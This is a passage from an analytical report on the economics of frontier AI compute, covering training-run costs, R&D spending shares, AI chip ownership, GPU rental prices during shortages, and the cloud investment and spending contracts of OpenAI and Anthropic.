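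Growth was also uneven. In early 2021 some observers argued that the trend in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* had ended around the time OpenAI published the analysis. By their count, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a likely cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion, compared with perhaps $5 million to $12 million for GPT-3.

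Estimates of the computation used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, ranged from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 operations because readers interpreted DeepMind's description of the training differently. The highest estimate would have roughly continued the old trend.

The skeptics were right that tenfold growth every year was over, but costs kept growing. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 (2020) at $4 million and that of GPT-4, released less than three years later, at $90 million, a rise of about threefold a year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year over the longer term. The pause probably had a commercial cause as well. In 2021 nobody had shown that a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars could earn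 the money back. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it much easier to believe that one could.

### Did the billion-dollar run arrive?

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The calculation starts from GPT-4:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The exponent is the number of years between March 2023 and January 2027. The low and high ends of the growth interval would give about $560 million and $2.3 billion, so the forecast was not very precise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected costs to rise faster. He said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

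GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released in February 2025, allows a first check. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, while the low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion. Because this estimate uses rental prices, the fair comparison is with the roughly $80 million for GPT-4. That is a fivefold rise in just under two years, or about 2.3-fold a year, which almost exactly matches the trend. Amodei's billion-dollar figure seems to have been early, at least for the runs that outsiders have been able to estimate.

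OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, broke this pattern by using less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI thinks that post-training a bigger model would have taken more time and compute, and that OpenAI chose to release a model sooner because of competition. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

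The writer Dror Poleg's inflation-adjusted chart, based on Epoch AI's database, tracks the most expensive training run to date. As of July 2026, that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The 2.4-fold annual trend would have led to about 18 times GPT-4's cost by then. The actual rise was about twofold a year, the bottom of the trend's interval.

The published estimates suggest that the billion-dollar training run is later than forecast, but Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models (those whose developers don't release the parameters) after early 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research and development, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half to final runs, as in 2024, OpenAI would have $2.5 billion for the final runs of all the models it released. One of those runs could easily cost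 $1 billion at rental prices. This gives some reason to think the forecast was about right, but those shares may have changed, and outsiders can't confirm it.

### Why cheaper computing did not help

Computing did get cheaper for most of this period. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, though rental prices rose in 2026. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 3.7 times as much compute after five years (1.3^5). Cottier and colleagues use a somewhat faster rate in their model, about 38 percent, which gives five times as much.

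Suppose a university group and a leading company each spend $1 million on a training run in the same year. Five years later the group still spends $1 million, while the company's spending has followed the 2.4-fold trend:

| | University group | Leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on one run | $1 million | $80 million |
| Compute, with the first year's run as 1 | 3.7 | about 300 |

Cheaper chips help large budgets as much as small ones, as in the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. If chips had become a hundred times cheaper over the five years, the group would have 100 units of compute and the company 8,000, which is still 80 times as much. For the same reason, the rental market could not close the gap, however competitive it became, unless providers charged small customers much less than large ones. Large customers usually get the discounts.

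The cost of a leading run rose because developers increased its compute four- to fivefold a year, while chips improved by only about 30 percent a year. Researchers had found that models improve fairly predictably with more parameters and more training data, so a bigger run was one of the safer ways to get a better model. Cheaper chips also made more ambitious projects worth attempting. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the whole industry as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something as it becomes cheaper that they end up spending more on it.

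### What the final run leaves out

A newcomer who rented enough chips for GPT-4.5's final run would not have known which designs and data would work at that size. OpenAI had first run many smaller experiments to find out, and most of the money went to those experiments, as it did for the grammar program whose cost Strubell and colleagues estimated.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI's cloud bill, which covers nearly all the computing it used, included $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. It also included research, reported as $1 billion, but OpenAI spreads this cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion, which brings research and development, including training, to about $5 billion.

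Only about $500 million of that, or 9.6 percent, went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. The figures are approximate because the reports relied on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. With the lower research figure, final runs would still make up only about 12 percent, so the result doesn't depend on the two-year assumption.

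It also doesn't seem to be peculiar to OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those bills with the estimated cost of the models that the two companies had released. Final runs took 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. About 40 percent of MiniMax's training cost came from a single video model whose compute the company had not disclosed, and leaving out that family of models brings its share down to about 12 percent. (The true share without video would be somewhat higher, since MiniMax also spent research money on those models.)

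Final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, while people fix errors or wait for results.

The full cost of R&D is also larger than the third method of Cottier and colleagues would suggest. They estimated development compute at about 2.2 times the final run, while OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about ten times its final runs. Cottier and colleagues counted the work behind one model, but OpenAI's total includes research that may only help later ones. Still, a company that wants to stay among the leaders has to fund both. Research also builds up knowledge that a new competitor would lack. Epoch AI points out that the research behind GPT-5 probably helps with GPT-6.

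Serving users, known as inference, takes another large share. It was about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, half in 2025. These figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

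Inference is a different kind of cost, because customers pay for it. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, twice what it spent on inference. A developer with many paying users can spend the surplus on research, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been able to rely on revenue alone. A newcomer has to raise its entire research budget from investors, years before it knows whether anyone will buy its product.

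### The yearly compute budget

The yearly compute budget is therefore a better guide to the price of competing at the frontier than the cost of one run. These are the available figures for the two leading developers that rent most of their computing:

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | (founded in 2021) |
| 2023 | | $433 million |
| 2024 | about $7 billion | just over 40% of OpenAI's |
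| 2025 | about $16 billion | just over 40% of OpenAI's |
| 2026 | about $50 billion, planned | $18.8 billion in nine months |

OpenAI's figures for 2017 and 2026 come from testimony by Brockman, now the company's president, in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The news digest *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race* lists Bloomberg's report of the comparison. Almost no university group could have afforded the $30 million in 2017, but a national science agency could have matched it without much trouble. Matching the $50 billion in 2026 would be a major decision for most governments.

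Budgets have recently grown faster than the cost of final runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's compute spending is rising about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. That was 58 percent of its revenue, up from 48 percent a quarter earlier, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Although Anthropic is one of the largest customers in the world, it bought about half of this compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

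Staff costs have become a smaller part of the total. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel that quarter, about 15 percent of its combined spending on staff and compute. Cottier and colleagues found 29 to 49 percent for their four models, and warned against assuming that the share would last. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's compute bill includes serving customers and its staff bill includes people who don't do research. But a small laboratory could once make up for having fewer chips by hiring talented people, and that is harder when chips account for most of the bill.

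Owning the machines would take far more money up front than renting them. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Renting let OpenAI and Anthropic reach that scale without first raising the money to build it. The cloud therefore helped new companies join the frontier, provided they could commit to spending billions of dollars a year.

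### Catching up costs less than leading

Developers can get a good model without spending $50 billion, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for building a strong model at a low reported cost. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity skills.

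All of this is true of companies that follow the leaders. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million, about 3 and 4 percent of OpenAI's bill for 2024. Denain and Wu write that a follower can save money by reading what the leaders publish, training on answers from their models, or learning that something is possible and no longer spending on alternatives. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to use in training.

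If followers can skip much of the experimentation, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Any savings depend on another company having already paid for the experiments. A company trying to surpass the best existing model has nobody to copy, so it saves little when last year's capabilities become cheaper.

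Fast followers may push the leaders to spend more. Epoch AI argues that a company can't keep a market advantage for long if its models stop improving, so it has to keep building better ones or compete on other services. If OpenAI had stopped at the model it had at the start of 2025, people could have run a comparable model on a home computer by about the start of 2026.

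## Who owns the AI chips, and who gets to use them?

A few very large companies own most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to 5 million H100 chips, with nearly 4 million of that coming from its own TPU chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent.

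### How Epoch AI counts chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from reported revenue and typical prices, and then who bought them. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for that. Analysts put Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centers brought in 88 percent of that total, so Microsoft accounted for about 22 percent of data center revenue (19 ÷ 0.88).

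Epoch AI then compares these shares with the buyers' capital spending. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data center sales. At that share, a smaller part of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia in 2025, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent. It counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's.

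The trend in these figures is more reliable than the level. Using the same data, Epoch AI's newsletter estimated that the five companies had about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent. That share is several points lower than the 71 percent estimate, but the rise is almost the same. Peak speed, the basis of the H100-equivalent, can also differ from speed on real work. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer, weeks or months before the chip starts running. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China, probably more than 100,000 in 2024, but that is too few to change the overall result.

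The hyperscalers' share may also have stopped rising. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' combined share of Nvidia's data center sales to 53 percent, from more than 55 percent earlier in 2025, and Nvidia's other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

### Which labs use the most compute

A count by user looks quite different. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

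| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

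(CoreWeave is a specialist GPU cloud, a smaller provider whose main business is renting out AI chips. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.)

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that the data centers it uses have 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Epoch AI converted that capacity into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill was similar, at 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a competitor's memo, in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't say how they divide chips between AI labs, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

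The five central estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all of those were running yet. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If installation takes six months, Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million were running, which raises the share to 51 percent. These figures leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. The five labs therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but they may have used more.

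OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all of their chips, are the best evidence that the cloud opened up the frontier. OpenAI went from using about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Anthropic went from about 209,000 to 1.19 million during 2025 alone. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would have needed about $72 billion to build what it was using at the end of 2025, more than four times its compute bill for that year. xAI joined the leaders by building its own data centers, but few founders can raise as much money as Musk. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to wealthy companies. Without rented chips, OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not be at the frontier.

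Anthropic's plans include setting up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). For now, it still relies on rented computing power. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute and $482 million on property and equipment.

The other 10 million or so H100-equivalents are used outside the five labs. Just over half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies that pay to use Google's own models. Outside estimates suggest that about half of Meta's AI chips were used in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI thinks the rest of the 10 million includes chips used by smaller language model developers, by companies that run open-weight models, and for work on images, biology and robotics. Many of these chips aren't available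 for newcomers to rent because they run their owners' products or are under long contracts with other customers.

### Could two labs take most of the supply?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent of the working stock at the end of 2025. Their share could grow quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI worked out what would happen if the two companies started with 20 percent and kept quadrupling while the total kept tripling. Their share would then grow by a third each year:

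share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. The result depends heavily on the inputs. After five years, the two companies reach 63 percent if they start at 15 percent, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and 43 percent if they start at 20 percent but grow 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold.

Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, and the assumption that the total can keep tripling is hard to defend for long. Five years of tripling would multiply the world's compute by 243. Everyone else's share would fall to 16 percent, but they would still have almost 50 times as much compute as they started with. Companies were already on course to invest nearly $1 trillion in AI chips and data centers in 2026, about 3 percent of US national income. Once the two labs had most of the supply, they could keep quadrupling only if investment more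 than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks that would require economic growth to accelerate dramatically.

Over the next two or three years, however, the two labs can gain share without the industry growing any faster, if they have money and willing sellers. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach at least about ten gigawatts in 2027, and Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than OpenAI's compute. Willing sellers are less certain, since Google and Meta need chips for themselves. I don't treat the 84 percent as a forecast, but a combined share of a third or more by 2028 seems quite plausible.

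### Why one GPU is easy to rent and a frontier cluster isn't

In normal times, anyone with a credit card can rent a single GPU for an hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, rentals of less than three months are often whatever capacity a provider has left over. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI labs find chips to rent, so it has an interest in this market. Most rentals by value run for longer, and contracts of four or five years are mainly for AI labs. A typical deal of that length covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 and H200.

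A frontier training run needs those chips in one place. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 30,000 H100s for four months if they average a third of their top speed. A developer couldn't rent 1,000 chips from each of 30 providers instead, because the links between the sites would be too slow. Even a company that owns several large data centers can struggle to connect them. SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data center to its others, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

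So the developer needs one provider with a very large cluster, and providers rarely keep one empty. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt cluster costs nearly $4 billion to build. Suppose a customer wants all 48,000 chips for a 90-day training run:

48,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ 104 million chip-hours

In early March 2026, Nvidia's B200, another Blackwell chip, rented for $2.31 an hour. At that price the customer would pay about $240 million, or 6 percent of the construction cost. By November SpaceX was asking about $11 an hour for Blackwell chips, which would bring in $1.1 billion, or 30 percent. At either price, a provider without a five-year contract would have to find other tenants to recover most of its money, at prices nobody could predict.

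A long contract also makes the cluster easier to finance. Specialist clouds borrow much of the money they need, and SemiAnalysis explains that a long contract lets them match the length of the loan to that of the customer's payments. The lender then relies mainly on the customer. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, makes the same point about the leases that Anthropic had signed by mid-2026 but not yet started, where Anthropic's promise to pay allows the owners to finance the buildings. A start-up with no revenue can't offer that. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract in place of an AI lab and passes the capacity on, which gives the lender a safer customer to rely on and the hyperscaler a share of the revenue.

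These contracts are risky for the labs too. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes money on its computing contracts for years, while its own customers can leave at any time. Signing one makes sense only if the company or its investors are confident of its future sales.

Larger customers also pay less per chip. Until November 2026, SpaceX charged its largest customers roughly $10 to $12 per Blackwell chip-hour and charged $15 to $15.50 for small clusters, which is 25 to 55 percent more. All this makes it hard to rent a cluster like GPT-4's for just a few months. A provider has little reason to accept such a short rental if another customer will take the same cluster for five years.

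### Prices in a shortage

These disadvantages grow when chips are scarce. In the shortage that began in 2023, a one-year H100 contract cost about $3 per chip-hour. Prices then fell for two years as supply caught up, before rising again:

| Date | Price per H100-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $3 | one-year contract, Epoch AI |
| 2024 | a little over $2 | one-year contract, Epoch AI |
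| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract, SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract, SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | hourly, Ornn |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | hourly, Ornn |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | transaction index, EconoTimes |

The figures from Ornn, a platform for trading AI computing, are from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The table mixes hourly and yearly prices, so small differences between rows mean little. But a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 rented for nearly as much in late 2026 as at the height of the first shortage, even though much better chips had come out. Rents for newer chips rose faster. The B200's rental price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later, according to Tunguz (2026), *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, and reached $6.75 by September.

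Epoch AI estimates that GPU prices had risen about 30 percent by May 2026 and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. SemiAnalysis lists more causes, including demand for Anthropic's coding tools, open-weight models, and AI-generated images and video. Memory chips had also become several times more expensive, so server makers raised their prices and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new clusters. The two leading labs probably explain a good part of the shortage, but small developers were also competing for chips with millions of people making AI videos.

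The higher price hardly matters to the smallest users. The hospital that needs eight H100s for a day would have paid about $330 at the lowest price in the table and $630 at the highest. A university group that needs 64 H100s for a month would have paid about $78,000 or $151,000, a serious difference for a research grant.

That group might not have found the chips at all. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half of the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Large labs also renewed contracts on their older chips, which would otherwise have come back onto the market. Some customers sublet parts of their clusters to others.

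### How Colossus 1 changed hands

Anthropic, which was also short of compute, announced in May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, the data center that its competitor xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee, to develop Grok models. The data center had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. According to Wccftech, the GPUs were a mixture of H100s, H200s and about 30,000 newer GB200s.

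That mixture of chips slows a large training run, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. It matters much less for inference, where small groups of chips can each answer different customers. Anthropic seems to have used at least part of the capacity for inference, since it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool the same day. This may explain why the building was worth more to Anthropic than to its owner.

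Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity, including some at the newer Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). A full year costs $15 billion, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

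The contract is less binding than the total suggests, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*, Musk described it as a 180-day lease, after which the notice period applies. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back if compute became "super tight". Anthropic could get 220,000 chips within weeks, but a competitor that sells its own model could take them back within months.

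Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, also agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026, according to Constellation Research. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. Reflection, a much smaller AI developer, signed up for GB300s at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month, which would rent roughly 13,000 to 21,000 chips at SpaceX's prices. Its deal is evidence that a newcomer can still rent a large cluster during a shortage if it can pay $1.8 billion a year.

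By late November the market seemed to be loosening. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news item on a SemiAnalysis client report, reports that SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to $10 to $12 an hour, about what its largest customers were paying. It also reports that Anthropic had decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

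Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took this as an early sign of a glut and expected new US limits on Chinese companies' use of rented chips to free up more capacity. It could be one, but only one provider's price cut is involved here. Its $5 rate was about 23 percent below the going rate for an H200, which implies a market price of about $6.50 an hour, still well above the $4.56 of two months earlier, in September. Renting all 50,000 chips would still cost about $2.2 billion a year.

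### Do specialist GPU clouds widen access?

Specialist GPU clouds seem like a remedy for concentration because they compete with the hyperscalers and many sell to small customers. Runpod and Lambda have built successful businesses on hourly rentals. EconoTimes' October survey of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers, far more than the handful of companies that dominate chip ownership. In 2024 and most of 2025, when these providers had spare chips, they competed hard on price. They helped bring the price of an H100 down to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, which benefited university groups and small companies.

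But most of the specialists' largest contracts are with the same few companies that lead the industry. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Microsoft rents capacity from specialist clouds and rents it out to its own customers. Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so the chips Microsoft rents don't add to its share, even though Microsoft decides who uses them. The hyperscalers may therefore control more of the world's compute than the 71 percent they own.

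The providers have good reason to prefer large customers, because a few big contracts bring in as much revenue as dozens of small ones, take less work to sell, and make it easier for the providers to borrow. SemiAnalysis found that the largest labs' long contracts already made up a very large proportion of the specialist market by early 2026. As chips became scarce, providers could also ask for longer contracts and larger advance payments. Smaller AI companies began signing for four years or more and paying over 20 percent up front, and some of the biggest specialist clouds stopped renting out single eight-GPU servers.

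## What did the cloud companies and the AI labs agree?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies that also own shares in them. In a typical deal, a cloud company invests in an AI lab, and the lab signs a cloud commitment (a promise to spend a set sum on that company's computers over several years). Other terms determine who else may sell the lab's models and how much of its technology the investor can see and use.

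The companies keep most of these terms secret, and much of what outsiders know comes from two disclosures. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had internal documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the agency can legally demand. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to reveal what it owes its suppliers.

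### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had to move its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which seems to have taken a long time. FTC staff found a change to OpenAI's public code labeled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months after the investment.

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with about 10,000 GPUs, built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". Microsoft called it the largest supercomputer ever built in the public cloud, but the public couldn't rent it. Less than two years earlier, fast.ai's team had rented 128 GPUs by the hour.

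Microsoft and OpenAI extended their deal in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. By September 2024 Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in total, and it reportedly added $750 million the next month. Microsoft also held broad rights to OpenAI's technology. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that Microsoft could carry on the work even if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

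Exclusivity became a problem for OpenAI once it needed more chips than Microsoft could deliver. By October 2024 OpenAI's leaders were reportedly complaining that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation. In the reorganization, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent and a promise from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

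From then on OpenAI could rent from anyone, and within days it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it up front and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its Amazon contract. But Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, so Amazon couldn't offer its customers the same direct access to the models.

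That right ended on April 27, 2026, under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced. OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

The amendment also ends Microsoft's payments to OpenAI of a share of its own sales, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. Under the previous terms, OpenAI's payments would have ended once a panel of experts confirmed that it had built artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

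| Date | Where OpenAI could get computing | Which clouds could offer its API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply new capacity | Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any provider | Azure only |
| April 2026 | Any provider, with Microsoft as the "primary" one | Any cloud, but new products usually appear on Azure first |

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its leading models and Codex coding tools were coming to Google Cloud, which belongs to one of its main competitors. For now this is a trial. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that Google invites the participants, who can use three OpenAI models for development and internal testing but can't build them into products for their own customers.

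### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies, Amazon and Google, and announced no exclusive arrangement with either. Amazon first invested $4 billion, then announced another $4 billion in November 2024, when it also became Anthropic's "primary training partner". Google had invested or promised $2.55 billion by late 2023. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft joined them in November 2025 with up to $5 billion, and Nvidia with up to $10 billion.

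The sums grew quickly in 2026. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June and could invest another $15 billion under the same arrangement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's promises to the cloud companies grew even faster. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took these minimums from the version of the filing that Anthropic submitted on November 2:

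| Cloud company | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computers. The Google and Amazon contracts contain a "true-up" clause, so if Anthropic had spent only $90 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would have to pay the other $20 billion. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement and doesn't fix the problem. The Microsoft contract is slightly more flexible, because Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

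*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute and infrastructure. The three contracts make up about 31 percent of that total. The rest includes chip leases and deals with other providers, such as SpaceX for its Colossus data centers. The total excludes a further order of Google's TPU chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

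Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google make its TPUs, leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the interest isn't due in cash either, because Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At 9 percent a year, $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion if Anthropic waited five years to pay it:

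$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ $1.56 billion

Google and Amazon release some of their funding only as Anthropic reaches milestones. Google can tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity is delivered. Anthropic blacked out the targets and chip prices in the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how hard the conditions are to meet.

None of this gives the investors votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners." Amazon has also agreed to keep its stake at or below 12 percent. Any power the cloud companies have over Anthropic comes from the contracts and from Anthropic's need for chips.

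### Investments that return as cloud spending

The FTC study covered three partnerships, in which Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. It mainly showed what the investors got for their money, using company documents from up to September 2024. To protect business secrets, FTC staff usually wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a given term without saying which, so a finding about one contract may not hold for the other two.

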